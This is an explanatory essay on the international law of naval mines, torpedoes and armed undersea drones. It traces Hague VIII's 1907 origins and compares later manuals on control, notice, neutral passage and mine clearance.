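# What naval mine and torpedo law teaches about governing autonomous underwater weapons

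## How mines, torpedoes and undersea drones find their targets

A naval mine is an explosive charge that a navy places in the water to damage or sink ships, or to keep them out of an area. A torpedo is a self-propelled underwater weapon that a submarine, ship or aircraft fires at a target, though sailors in the American Civil War called their mines torpedoes (Letts, 2017, *Naval mines*). An undersea drone, or uncrewed underwater vehicle, is a submersible with nobody aboard. Companies and navies mostly use drones to survey the seabed, inspect structures or hunt for mines, but some drones carry weapons or are themselves weapons. Ukraine used one to attack a Russian submarine in the Black Sea in December 2025, according to O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*.

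Before a crew lays a mine, fires a torpedo or launches a drone, people decide where the weapon will go and what will set it off. After release, with most of these weapons, no person chooses the target, and a mechanism or program responds to whatever the weapon encounters.

Navies first used mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and those mines went on damaging merchant ships long after the fighting stopped. States responded by signing a convention on mines at The Hague in 1907. Usually known as Hague VIII, it is still the only treaty devoted to the weapon. In March 2026, *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) listed mines among the weapons then closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

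### The moored contact mine

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. The minelayer drops the mine and its anchor together. The anchor sinks to the seabed, and the mine, which has enough air in its case to float, rises on a cable to a depth at which a passing hull will strike it. Until the mine is well under water, a safety device holds the detonator away from the main charge to protect the minelayer.

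The best-known mine trigger is a soft lead horn that sticks out of the case. When a ship bends the horn, a glass phial inside it breaks and releases acid, which completes a small battery whose current fires the charge. These horns are still among the most widely used triggers, according to Goodwin's *An Introduction to Naval Mines and Mine Warfare*, an abridgement of a book by the Royal Navy captain Chris O'Flaherty. Goodwin also describes a lever on the mooring that makes the mine safe if the mine breaks loose.

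A person decides where the mine lies, how deep it floats and when it goes into the water. The depth setting limits the targets somewhat, since a fishing boat may pass over a mine that a tanker would hit. Otherwise, the target is the first hull to touch one of the mine's horns, whatever flag the ship flies. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an old US Navy textbook available on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, says that such mines, once planted and armed, work without human intervention and cannot tell friendly vessels from hostile ones. Any such discrimination has to come from the officer who knows, or guesses, who will sail through that water.

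### The influence mine

An influence mine senses a ship without contact. A moving steel ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field, makes noise, shakes the seabed slightly and lowers the water pressure beneath it, and a mine with the right sensors can detect any of these effects. Most influence mines lie on the seabed in fairly shallow water.

After the minelayer leaves, a clock keeps the mine's firing circuit off for a period called the arming delay, which can last several days on some Iranian mines, according to Sutton. The sensors then turn on. In many designs, one sensor, such as an acoustic one, activates the mine, and a second, such as a magnetic one, must confirm that a ship is present within a fixed interval before anything else happens.

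The electronics then compare the signal with a target profile, the set of signals that the weapon treats as a target. Early profiles were simple. The acoustic mines in the old Navy textbook responded to noise that grew at roughly the rate at which a ship approaches. A sudden bang shut the mine down for a while, a very slow rise produced no response, and designers had to ensure that a school of porpoises would not set it off. Current profiles are more detailed. According to CIMSEC's *Modern Naval Mines*, the firing mechanism that the US Navy is fitting to its bottom mines detects magnetic, acoustic, seismic and pressure signals, and technicians load the processing rules beforehand. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), a study by an American scientific advisory body, describes sensors that can distinguish between types of vessel, though how reliably they do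 so in a busy strait is harder to establish.

Many influence mines have a ship counter, which lets a preset number of matching ships pass before the mine fires at the next one. The counter is meant to defeat minesweepers, whose crews can pass over the same spot several times and wrongly conclude that the water is clear. It also means that an officer who sets the counter to five has chosen the sixth matching ship as the target without knowing which ship that will be.

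The last step for a mine that never fires is self-deactivation. A timer drains or disconnects the battery after a set period, or the battery dies on its own. American mines off North Vietnam were designed to deactivate, and US crews sent to clear them in 1973 found that most had already done so, according to War on the Rocks.

An officer who lays an influence mine decides far more in advance than one who lays a contact mine, including the target profile, the arming delay, the number of ships to let pass and how long the mine stays active. These choices are based on a forecast, because which ship matches the profile, and when, depends on traffic the officer will never see.

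### Armed and controlled mines

Lawyers care less about what triggers a mine than about whether it can go off by itself. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 11-10B* is the 2022 edition of the handbook on the law of naval operations that American naval commanders use. It distinguishes armed mines, which can explode without further human action once preset conditions occur, from controlled mines, which cannot explode until a person activates them. Under the handbook, a controlled mine becomes an armed mine when someone sends the arming order.

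That order has usually travelled only as far as a cable reaches. The National Research Council lists a Danish controlled mine that works 12 kilometres or more from its operator. Navies can also switch some mines on and off with coded sound signals, as Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014) notes.

"Controlled" covers different human roles, though. The old Navy textbook describes three choices for a shore station's crew when a ship trips a sensor in their minefield. They can watch, send a signal that fires that mine at that ship, or set the equipment to return the firing signal automatically. With the automatic setting, the crew activates the field but no longer decides whether to fire at each ship. The hardware is identical in all three cases, so readers can tell little about the crew's role from the label "controlled".

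### The homing torpedo

A torpedo crew normally aims at a particular ship. Before firing, they track it by sonar, judge what it is and where it is heading, and set the torpedo's course, depth limits and the distance it will run before its own sonar turns on. Many torpedoes trail a thin wire that lets the crew steer the weapon or call it off until the wire breaks or they cut it.

The torpedo begins its search at the end of the run-out. It follows a snaking or circling path while its seeker either listens for propeller noise (passive homing) or sends out pulses and times the echoes (active homing). When a contact meets the seeker's criteria, the guidance turns the torpedo towards it and keeps correcting the course. If the seeker loses contact, the search starts again. The charge explodes against the hull or just beneath it. If the torpedo finds nothing, it runs out of fuel or battery power.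 The American handbook requires torpedoes to be designed to sink or otherwise become harmless when this happens, because a stray torpedo endangers shipping as a drifting mine does.

With a homing torpedo, a person chooses the target ship and the torpedo steers toward an echo. The echo usually comes from that ship, but it may come from a neutral freighter crossing the search area, and without a guidance wire nobody can intervene. The short running time limits this danger. At 40 knots a torpedo covers ten nautical miles in 15 minutes, and the crew that fires it has a fair idea of what else is afloat nearby. An encapsulated torpedo is a moored mine that holds a homing torpedo and launches it when its sensors detect a matching target. That time limit doesn't apply to it, because months may pass between laying and launch.

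### Why an undersea drone is usually out of reach

An armed undersea drone on a long mission stays active for a long time, as a mine does, but it also moves. At three knots, a brisk walking pace, it covers more than 2,000 nautical miles in thirty days, and the people who launched it cannot know what ships will lie along the route. Its software has to navigate without satellite positioning, which does not work under water, and compare sonar contacts with a target profile, much as an influence mine does. With aerial drones, a person looks at the picture sent by radio and gives the order to fire.

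That solution fails underwater because seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave drives small currents in the water and loses its energy to them, and higher frequencies fade sooner. Satellite signals disappear within centimetres of the surface. Navies can reach submerged submarines with very low frequency radio, but those signals penetrate only ten or twenty metres, need enormous transmitters on shore and carry little more than short text in one direction.

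Sound travels much further through seawater than radio does, and drones can communicate through acoustic modems, but the link is slow. Sound moves through the sea at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a drone 50 kilometres away takes more than half a minute to arrive, and the reply takes as long again. At a thousand bits a second, a respectable data rate over several kilometres, a 100-kilobyte sonar image takes over thirteen minutes to send, provided echoes from the surface and the seabed do not garble it. An enemy with underwater microphones can also take a bearing on every transmission. The drone could instead come up and raise an antenna, but it could then be detected by radar or by sight.

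*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes whether a navy can communicate with an underwater drone from whether it wants to. Silence hides the drone and leaves an enemy less to jam or take over. It also prevents the navy from updating the mission, checking that the drone still works or signalling that the war has ended. UNIDIR expected better technology to ease some of these problems, though not soon for long missions, and little has changed in the decade since. In November 2026, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that basic physics still limits communication with distant drones.

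A command to stand down, however, is only a few bits long, while a target image is hundreds of thousands. Sound-controlled mines show that such a command can get through at short range, so a navy that knew where its drone was and could put a ship or a buoy near it might be able to switch it off. Showing a person the target and waiting for an answer is much harder.

### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, which includes the law of naval warfare, limits how wars are fought. Its rules come from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which is what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

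The limits of Hague VIII show why custom matters so much at sea. The convention applies only when every state in the war has joined it (Article 7), and Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, found that no war since 1907 has strictly met that test. On its face, it also covers only torpedoes and automatic contact mines, which leaves out every influence mine. The Chatham House group nevertheless took its rules to have become custom, binding on all states, while Adam Roberts and Richard Guelff, whom Letts cites, left open whether they had. According to UNIDIR, nobody disputes that the general rules on attacks apply at sea, although few treaty provisions explain how.

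In those general rules, a belligerent is a state fighting the war. A neutral is a state taking no part in it, and the term also covers that state's ships, which continue to trade in the same waters. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A warship is a military objective by nature. A merchant ship may become one by use, for instance by sailing in an enemy convoy, but joining the convoy does not change the sound of its engines.

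Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives. A weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective is unlawful in itself, and the American handbook gives the drifting armed contact mine as an example. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. All three require a person to make a judgement. Someone firing a gun makes it seconds beforehand, but with an armed mine the last chance may come at release, weeks before a ship appears.

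Lawyers often write manuals where treaties provide little detail. The most influential one on naval warfare is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which a group of legal and naval experts completed in 1994. It is not legally binding, so its authority depends on whether states follow it. Rule 84, for example, requires belligerents to record where they have laid mines, a duty that Hague VIII only implies, and the American handbook now contains the same requirement. Haines saw evidence that the manual's mine rules were becoming customary law.

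Other experts have doubts about parts of the San Remo Manual. Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, describes it as authoritative but partly outdated. The US Naval War College published a rival, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, in 2023 and revised it in 2025, aiming to restate only the law as it stands. Mantı (2025), in a symposium paper also titled *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, writes that the project grew partly out of a suspicion that some San Remo rules expressed humanitarian hopes rather than existing law. Agreement between both manuals and the handbooks of several navies is therefore strong evidence that a rule is law, while a rule supported by only one group of experts remains open to dispute.

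For more than a century, the law has allowed navies to leave the choice of target to a contact horn, a magnet or a microphone, subject to conditions.

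## The 1907 rule that a weapon out of control must become harmless

States wrote one of the oldest of these conditions, Article 1 of Hague VIII, in response to one disaster. It requires a mine or torpedo to become unable to explode once its user no longer controls it, immediately or within an hour.

### Mines adrift off China

In the Russo-Japanese War, both navies mined the approaches to Port Arthur, a fortified harbour in northern China. A US Navy memorandum in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906) puts the number of mines at 3,000 to 5,000, reportedly moored with chain. The chains corroded or chafed through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. If the chain broke near the seabed, its weight pulled the mine under, and the mine drifted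 out of sight.

Ships reported 100 to 150 drifting mines to harbour officials on the Chinese coast, and the Navy believed these were a small fraction of the total. In September 1905 an American squadron passed the Shandong promontory safely on its way to Shanghai. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists nineteen ships that drifting mines destroyed between 1904 and 1906. Twelve of them were from China, Britain, Germany or the United States, which were neutral in the war.

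In August 1906 a French diplomat passed on a complaint from the Paris chamber of commerce and asked whether Washington would support an international agreement. The Secretary of State replied that mines were as legitimate as torpedoes, but that a belligerent could use them only under "reasonable control", by which he meant control over both the area they endangered and how long they stayed dangerous. He suggested that a drifting mine should threaten no more water than a torpedo does on its run. The Navy opposed any agreement that banned mines altogether, because the United States had a long coastline and mines defended harbours more cheaply than anything else that worked as well.

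### The bargaining in 1907

The Second Hague Peace Conference took up the subject the following summer. *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences* (Higgins, 1909), a commentary based largely on the official records, reprints the Chinese delegate's statement to the committee on mines. The delegate said that China still had to equip coastal vessels with special gear to raise and destroy floating mines. China estimated that five to six hundred of its people had died on coasters, fishing boats, junks and sampans lost with all hands. The estimate is the Chinese government's own and is hard to verify because those boats left no witnesses, but the American list of nineteen ships makes it believable.

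Britain presented the strictest proposal. It would have banned drifting contact mines and anchored ones that stayed live after breaking loose. Belligerents could have laid mines only in their own or the enemy's territorial waters, or up to ten miles off a naval port. The draft also called it desirable that every contact mine should stop being dangerous after a "reasonable period". The historian Richard Dunley, in *Mines*, describes the British aim as a ban on mines, but the draft that Higgins prints would still have let navies mine coasts. The British naval delegate, Captain Ottley, also had no objection to mines that a crew on shore controlled by electric wire.

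Captain Castiglia of Italy argued that mines gave weaker navies a cheap defence, and that a ship fleeing a stronger one might save itself by dropping drifting mines in its wake. To accommodate such ships, he proposed a one-hour limit, which would allow drifting mines if they became harmless within an hour of laying. Japan proposed much the same, and Britain accepted.

Germany's delegates asked to lay mines anywhere in the theatre of war, which they defined to include waters where the approach of the two sides' forces might lead to a battle. Admiral Siegel pointed out that a blockading squadron might lie twenty miles off the coast, where a defender who could lay mines only in territorial waters could not reach it. He also thought a one-hour limit would make mines useless to a weak force in flight. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, speaking for Germany at the final session, argued that rules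 which navies could not keep in an emergency would weaken respect for the law in general, and that conscience and good sense would restrain officers better. Higgins found this unconvincing, since no state relies on conscience alone to protect life and property at home.

Germany also offered to give up all drifting mines for five years. Fifteen delegations, including Britain and the United States, voted for the idea, nine voted against, and the other twenty abstained or were absent. The committee treated the vote as inconclusive and went back to the one-hour rule.

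Limits on where navies could lay mines did worse. An article that kept anchored mines inside territorial waters passed by 15 votes to 11, and a Colombian amendment that would have allowed them only for defending one's own coast passed by 16 to 15. The committee later dropped both because it kept only what an absolute majority of delegations had supported. Dunley blames the United States as well as Germany for the weak result. A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *The Peace Convention* (1907) likewise reported in September that Germany, Russia, France and "possibly the United States" were refusing precautions that Britain and Japan thought imperative. Higgins's account partly supports this, since General Porter, for the United States, accepted only a few articles of the committee's draft.

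The conference also dropped a time limit on anchored mines. One version of the text let belligerents lay anchored mines on the high seas, in the area of their immediate operations, if the mines became harmless within two hours of the layers abandoning them. *The Peace Convention* (1907), a press cable printed in New Zealand's Colonist, reported that Britain accepted this in August while Germany resisted it, with Austrian and Russian support. By September the British delegate Sir Ernest Satow was attacking the article. He said it permitted belligerents to strew the high seas with mines, and he thought the two-hour requirement impracticable. The committee deleted the article by 28 votes to none. Satow had wanted to replace it with a ban on anchored mines in the open sea, but he did not get one.

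When the conference adopted the convention in October 1907, Satow declared that it was only a partial solution, and that nobody should presume an act lawful merely because the convention did not forbid it. The convention's strictest surviving rules dealt with how a weapon is built. The delegates were probably able to agree on those rules because a navy could keep its minefields if it fitted the right mechanism.

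### What Article 1 requires

The *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) contains three prohibitions in its first article. States may not:

1. lay unanchored automatic contact mines, unless their construction makes them harmless "one hour at most" after the layer's control ends;
2. lay anchored automatic contact mines, unless a mine that breaks its mooring becomes harmless immediately;
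3. use torpedoes that stay dangerous after they "have missed their mark".

The convention does not define control. The Chatham House summary paraphrases the first prohibition as requiring a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour of being laid. For most drifting mines the two rules are equivalent, because the crew loses control when the mine enters the water. But under the treaty the hour starts when control ends, so if a crew kept a floating mine on a line behind their boat, the hour would begin when they let go.

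Each prohibition relies on a different kind of control. For a drifting mine, the control is a time limit, which also confines the mine roughly to one area, because a two-knot current carries it only two nautical miles in an hour. For an anchored mine, the control is the mooring, which keeps the mine where the navy put it, so the navy can chart the place and warn shipping to keep away (a duty that Article 3 imposes, with qualifications). For a torpedo, control lasts for the length of its run, which limits both distance and time.

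The drifting mine and the torpedo pass both of the Secretary of State's tests, area and duration. The anchored mine passes only the area test, because Article 1 does not limit how long it can stay armed.

Article 1 also does not require anyone to choose the ship that the weapon hits. All three prohibitions concern the weapon's mechanism once the user no longer controls it, and none covers how the weapon finds a target before then. A drifting mine that sinks a neutral ferry fifty minutes after release complies with the one-hour limit, and an anchored mine that sinks the ferry while still on its chain also complies with the article. The third prohibition comes closest to assuming a human choice, since a torpedo that has "missed its mark" must have had a target. Yet a crew that fired blindly into a crowded anchorage would comply with it if the torpedo became harmless afterwards. Other rules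 may still make all three attacks unlawful. The duties of distinction and precaution apply alongside the convention, and Satow's declaration was meant to preserve arguments of that kind.

The delegates knew of observation mines, an early kind of controlled mine wired to the shore, which left the decision to detonate with a person. Higgins calls them harmless to peaceful shipping, and the convention does not restrict them. None of the proposals he records would have made such control compulsory. Santiago Pérez Triana of Colombia deplored mines as the work of "an absent enemy", but his remedy was to restrict where states could lay them. In a January 1919 memorandum titled *Naval Mines*, the American admiral William Benson proposed to keep the one-hour limit and also to forbid drifting mines except against a vessel "in sight and recognised" as an enemy ship liable to attack. This would have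 required a person to identify the target, but Hague VIII never acquired such a provision.

### Old mines, missing parties and custom

The preamble concedes that the state of affairs "makes it impossible to forbid the employment of automatic submarine contact mines". No major navy had been willing to give up mines in the negotiations, so the convention only restricted them until states could agree on something better.

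Article 6 weakened the compromise further. States whose mines did not yet meet the new standard undertook to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Satow proposed to allow one year for drifting mines and three for anchored ones. His amendment drew 17 votes for and 9 against, with 18 delegations abstaining or absent, and the committee did not pursue it. The Ottoman delegation refused to promise any conversion. Russia had wanted every mine and torpedo to become harmless only "as far as it is possible". The conference left those words out of Article 1, but Article 6 gave any state with old stock much the same latitude. Higgins thought Article 6 effectively nullified Article 1, because a belligerent could always plead that it had lacked the money or the time. That plea would be hard to take seriously more than a century later, though the text still sets no deadline.

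Under Article 7, Hague VIII applies only if every belligerent in a war is a party to it. Russia never signed, so the convention did not formally govern the First World War, even between Britain and Germany, which had both ratified it in 1909.

The Dutch government's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, which the Netherlands keeps as the treaty's depositary, lists 32 present-day states as parties, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, China and India. Another sixteen signed in 1907 but never ratified, among them Italy, Türkiye and Iran. Russia, Spain, Portugal and Sweden do not appear in the record. Thailand, then Siam, is a party but reserved its position on the one-hour rule. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, a commentary on the mining of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, cites that rule against Iran. Because Iran never ratified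 the convention, any such charge has to rest on customary law.

Article 12 committed the parties to reopen the question of contact mines six months before the convention's first seven years ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. The first ratifications took effect in January 1910, so the date fell in July 1916, during the First World War. The third conference never met. Under Article 11, the convention remains in force for every state that does not withdraw, and the Dutch record lists no withdrawals.

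Whether the 1907 rules bind states that never joined is less clear than many writers assume. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, criticizes scholars who call the convention customary law for ignoring Article 7, which expressly limits it to the states that joined. He adds that most coastal states could have joined later and chose not to, and that the International Court of Justice has mentioned the convention in two cases without calling it custom. He still concludes that navies must follow its substance, because he thinks the individual articles apply general principles, such as distinction and precautions, that bind everyone.

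That argument supports some parts of Article 1 better than others. The duty not to release a weapon that will wander among neutral shipping follows from distinction, because nobody can direct such a weapon at a military objective. The one-hour limit does not follow from distinction but reflects what the delegates of 1907 could agree on, and it binds a non-party only if states have since treated that particular limit as law.

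### From contact mines to all mines

Lawyers kept the 1907 formula and widened it. The 1913 Oxford manual of naval war, a restatement by international lawyers whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes, repeated the one-hour and torpedo rules and added the ban on contact mines in the open sea that Britain had failed to get. The later San Remo Manual, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, contains no general ban on mining the high seas. It keeps all three parts of Article 1, in rules 79, 81 and 82, but drops the words "automatic" and "contact", so by its wording the requirements also cover magnetic, acoustic and pressure mines.

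Plotnikov found that several states' military manuals also apply the rule to influence mines. Britain's manual, which borrows heavily from San Remo, makes no distinction between contact and influence mines, and New Zealand's covers any mine "laid or released at sea". The German and French manuals do not address the question. He found no state that claims influence mines are exempt, which is decent evidence of a shared view, though the silent manuals support neither side.

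The changes in wording also change what the rules require. The 1907 text required a torpedo to become harmless once it had missed. Rule 79 of the San Remo Manual bans torpedoes that do not sink or otherwise become harmless "when they have completed their run". A modern homing torpedo can lose its target, circle and attack again. On a strict reading, the 1907 text requires it to become harmless after the first pass, whereas Rule 79 lets it keep searching until its fuel or battery runs out. But Rule 79 sets no maximum length for a run. A torpedo's run lasts minutes, while the designer of an armed undersea drone might describe sixty days at sea as a single run. Whether the law would accept that depends on whether the drone counts as a torpedo.

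Rule 82 keeps the one-hour limit for free-floating mines and adds that they must be directed against a military objective. This requirement comes closer to Benson's proposal than anything else in the three rules. Whoever releases the mine must have a lawful target in mind, such as a pursuing warship, although the mine will still explode against whatever reaches it first.

Rule 81 replaces the broken-mooring rule. Parties may lay only mines that are effectively neutralized once they come loose or once control over them is "otherwise lost". The second condition is new. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts 2014) draws from the manual the principle that belligerents must keep some control over their mines, or be able to make them safe if they lose it. If control meant the power to intervene, control over an ordinary armed mine would be lost as soon as the minelayer sailed away, and rule 81 would make nearly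 every independent mine unlawful. That reading cannot be right, because rule 83 regulates the laying of armed mines and rule 90 requires states to clear mines after the fighting ends. Control must mean something weaker, probably that the mine stays where it was laid and works as it was set. On that reading, "otherwise lost" would cover a remotely controlled mine whose link has failed, or a self-propelled one that has strayed from its programmed position. The manual's rules do not state this explicitly.

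### The mine that never breaks loose

Suppose a navy lays a moored contact mine in a shipping lane, on a chain that does not corrode. The war ends and the navy clears most of the field but misses this mine, which sinks a ferry eight years later. Article 1 has not been breached. The one-hour limit never applied because the mine was anchored, and since the chain held, the duty to become harmless never arose. The result is the same under San Remo rule 81, because the mine was still where the navy had laid it.

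The mines off Port Arthur became a menace along hundreds of miles of coast because their chains failed. Stronger chains would have kept them where ships could have avoided them, but would also have kept them armed for longer. Unlike an influence mine, a contact mine with lead horns has no battery that runs down while it waits, so it stays dangerous until age ruins its parts or its explosive. The rule has the same gap for an influence mine that rests on the seabed, because it has no mooring to break, but its battery limits its life.

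Articles 3 and 5 deal with part of the problem, but they require only effort. Under Article 3 belligerents promise to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and under Article 5 to do their utmost to remove them after the war. A navy that tries hard and fails has kept these promises, but a navy that lays a mine without a working mooring switch has broken Article 1 whatever its intentions.

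The San Remo Manual also sets no maximum life for a moored or bottom mine. In 1907 there was a technical excuse for the omission, because Satow doubted that anyone could build an anchored mine that reliably disarmed itself after two hours. The American mines off North Vietnam, which deactivated themselves after a much longer period, show that designers had solved the general problem by 1973.

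## Where mines may be laid, who must be warned and who is responsible

A moored mine that stays on its chain can lie armed for years without breaching Article 1 of Hague VIII. The safety of shipping therefore depends on other rules, which cover where a navy may lay mines, whom it must warn and its duty to remove the mines afterwards. Articles 2 to 5 of the convention contain the oldest of these rules, and the San Remo Manual has a longer set.

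### Mines against trade

Article 2 of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* forbids belligerents to lay such mines off the enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes the ban easy to evade. A navy that mines a commercial harbour can claim a second object, such as sinking a patrol boat berthed there or forcing the enemy to keep minesweepers at home. The test depends on the minelayer's intent, and the best evidence of that is in the minelayer's own files. Even so, France and Germany reserved their position on the article.

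A navy may mine enemy ports as part of a blockade, even if the mines incidentally affect commercial shipping, according to *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (Pedrozo, 2024), a summary of the law by a professor at the US Naval War College. The US Marine Corps handbook contains the same rule. "Incidentally" understates the effect, because a blockade is meant to stop ships of every flag from entering or leaving the enemy's ports.

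The San Remo Manual, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, is harder to reconcile with a blockade enforced by mines alone. Under rule 98, a warship may capture a merchant ship that it reasonably believes is breaching a blockade, but may attack it only if the ship clearly resists capture after a warning. A mine cannot stop a ship, search it or accept its surrender. Rule 97 lets a navy combine lawful methods in a blockade as long as the combination does not break the manual's other rules. On this reading, mines can support warships that enforce a blockade, but mines alone would sink ships that the rules only allow a navy to capture.

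Rule 80 of the manual replaces the "sole object" test. It requires a navy laying any kind of mine to have a legitimate military purpose, which can include denying areas of sea to the enemy. The practical difference is probably small, because a navy that could find a second object under Article 2 could usually call the operation sea denial under rule 80.

### Notice, and the mines that need none

Article 3 requires a belligerent that lays anchored contact mines to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. If the mines cease to be under surveillance, it must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". So under the 1907 text, a navy owes no notice while it keeps its minefield under surveillance. Surveillance means that someone, such as a patrol boat's crew, is close enough to wave ships away. Pedrozo still lists it among the precautions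 open to a navy.

The text sets no limit on how long military needs can delay a notice. Because an undisclosed minefield makes a better ambush, a navy could argue that the need lasts until the minefield sinks its first ship. Under Article 4, however, a neutral state that mines its own coast must warn shipowners in advance and tell other governments at once.

Rule 83 of the San Remo Manual drops the allowance for military needs. It requires belligerents to give notice when they lay armed mines or arm mines already in the water, "unless the mines can only detonate against vessels which are military objectives".

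The exemption is sensible because notice protects ships that a mine might hit by mistake. If the mine cannot make that mistake, notice helps only the enemy, who learns where to sweep. The exemption also gives navies an incentive to buy mines that are better at telling targets from other ships. But the navy that benefits from secrecy also decides whether its mines qualify, and outsiders cannot test that judgement until a mine sinks the wrong ship.

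The words "can only" exclude a mine that usually, but not always, recognises warships. A neutral frigate is not a military objective, although it may sound much like an enemy one, and neither is an enemy hospital ship. Read literally, the exemption would cover very few mines, and a navy that relied on a manufacturer's claim of good discrimination would be reading it too loosely. On a related point, the Chatham House workshop summary goes further than the manual and allows a discriminating mine to stay active even after it breaks loose, whereas San Remo rule 81 requires neutralization without any such exception. In both cases a target profile replaces an older safeguard, so an error in the profile does more harm.

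The American handbook requires international notice of where mines lie as soon as military needs permit, with no exemption for selective mines. It therefore covers more mines than the San Remo rule but allows more delay. In the introduction to the San Remo Manual, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law concedes that a few provisions might be "progressive developments in the law". The manual's exemption for selective mines may be one of them.

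A revised San Remo Manual could settle the point, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the 1994 rules still stand. A small group of experts began the update in 2019, and the pandemic then disrupted its organisation and funding, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) reported that the update was still under way in October 2025. The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), written by one of that rival manual's authors, lists no change to the mine rules in its latest revision.

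States have recently restated the general duty to warn without making it more precise. *Naval warfare*, released in September 2026 as part of the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, resulted from consultations led by Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC. It recommends "clear notification" to keep civilian navigation going during hostilities, and expressly creates no new obligations.

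Ships that ignore a warning notice don't become lawful targets. Under rule 105, a belligerent that declares a dangerous zone keeps all its duties inside it, so a freighter whose master missed the broadcast is still a civilian ship. Notice works best for weapons that stay in one place. The danger zone for an armed undersea drone on a long patrol would have to cover its whole route, and a warning about 2,000 miles of sea would be of little use to a ship's master. The American handbook already forbids navies to mine "areas of indefinite extent in international waters".

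### Passage for neutral ships

Belligerents may not mine neutral waters, which include a neutral state's ports and its territorial sea, the coastal belt up to 12 nautical miles wide (rule 86). Elsewhere they may lay mines if neutral ships can still get through. When a belligerent first mines its own waters or the enemy's, it should let neutral ships leave freely (rule 85). A minefield must not in practice cut neutral waters off from international waters (rule 87). On the high seas, the minelayer must have due regard for other users, for example by providing safe alternative routes (rule 88).

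A belligerent may even mine the exclusive economic zone of a neutral state, the area up to 200 nautical miles from shore where that state controls fishing and drilling. Rule 35 requires the belligerent to notify that state and ensure the size of the minefield and the type of mine do not endanger offshore installations.

Straits cause the most difficulty. Rule 89 forbids a minelayer to impede transit through an international strait unless safe and convenient alternative routes exist. The American handbook allows mines to channel neutral ships through a strait but not to deny them transit. Pedrozo, relying on the Pentagon's law of war manual and the Newport Manual, writes that a belligerent may close a strait if neutrals have a convenient or commercially acceptable alternative. The Strait of Hormuz, where mines again threatened shipping in 2026, has no alternative by sea, so all three texts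 forbid closing it. They could differ on the Strait of Malacca, because ships can take a longer route through Indonesia.

Such rules suit a weapon that cannot tell ships apart, because they steer away the ships it should not hit.

### Clearing the field

Under Article 5 of Hague VIII, each power clears its own mines after the war, except for anchored mines it laid off the enemy's coast. The minelayer reports the positions of those mines and the coastal state clears its own waters, so clearance depends on the minelayer's records. Rule 90 of the San Remo Manual keeps this division of labour but allows a party to render mines harmless instead of removing them. Under Rule 91, the parties should seek agreement with each other, and where appropriate with other states and international organisations, on help with clearance. Rule 92 lets neutral states clear unlawfully laid mines without compromising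 their neutrality.

Former enemies can also agree to different terms. The 1973 agreement that ended the American war in Vietnam required the United States to clear or disable every mine in North Vietnam's waters, Pedrozo notes. Most of those mines had already shut themselves off, according to War on the Rocks, but the Americans still had to send crews. A ship's master cannot tell an expired mine from a live one, so somebody has to check the water before traffic returns.

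Plotnikov applies the same duty to sea drones. In his example, a navy anchors drones off an enemy coast and programs them to attack ships with the features of enemy warships, and the war then ends. He argues that Article 5 is the closest analogy and that the state that put the drones there must see to their removal. This reading is sensible for anchored drones, but a state would have to locate a roaming drone before it could remove it.

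### Mining in peacetime

States sometimes lay mines in peacetime, when the law of the sea matters more than Hague VIII. Under the right of innocent passage, foreign ships may cross another state's territorial sea as long as they do nothing harmful there. A coastal state may suspend that right only temporarily. Whether a mine can go off by itself matters more in peacetime than in war, because a controlled mine that nobody has activated does not endanger a passing ship.

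The Newport Manual restates the law of armed conflict at sea, so the American handbook is a better guide to peacetime. The handbook's March 2022 edition was still current in July 2026, according to the U.S. Marine Corps. The table summarises the handbook's rules, with one entry from Chatham House where the law is unsettled.

| Waters | Armed mines | Controlled mines |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own internal waters, such as ports and rivers | Yes, with or without notice | Yes, with or without notice |
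| Its own territorial sea and archipelagic waters | Yes, if national security requires it, with international notice; they must go when the threat ends | Yes, with no duty to notify or remove |
| Another state's internal, territorial or archipelagic waters | Only with that state's consent | Only with that state's consent |
| International straits and archipelagic sea lanes | No | Unsettled, according to Chatham House |
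| International waters | Only under the most demanding needs of self-defence, with prior notice | Yes, if they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses |

Under the handbook, a state that lays armed mines in international waters in peacetime must keep a presence on the scene to warn approaching ships. No wartime rule requires as much human involvement. The people on the scene do not choose targets, but they can save a ship that a mine would otherwise hit.

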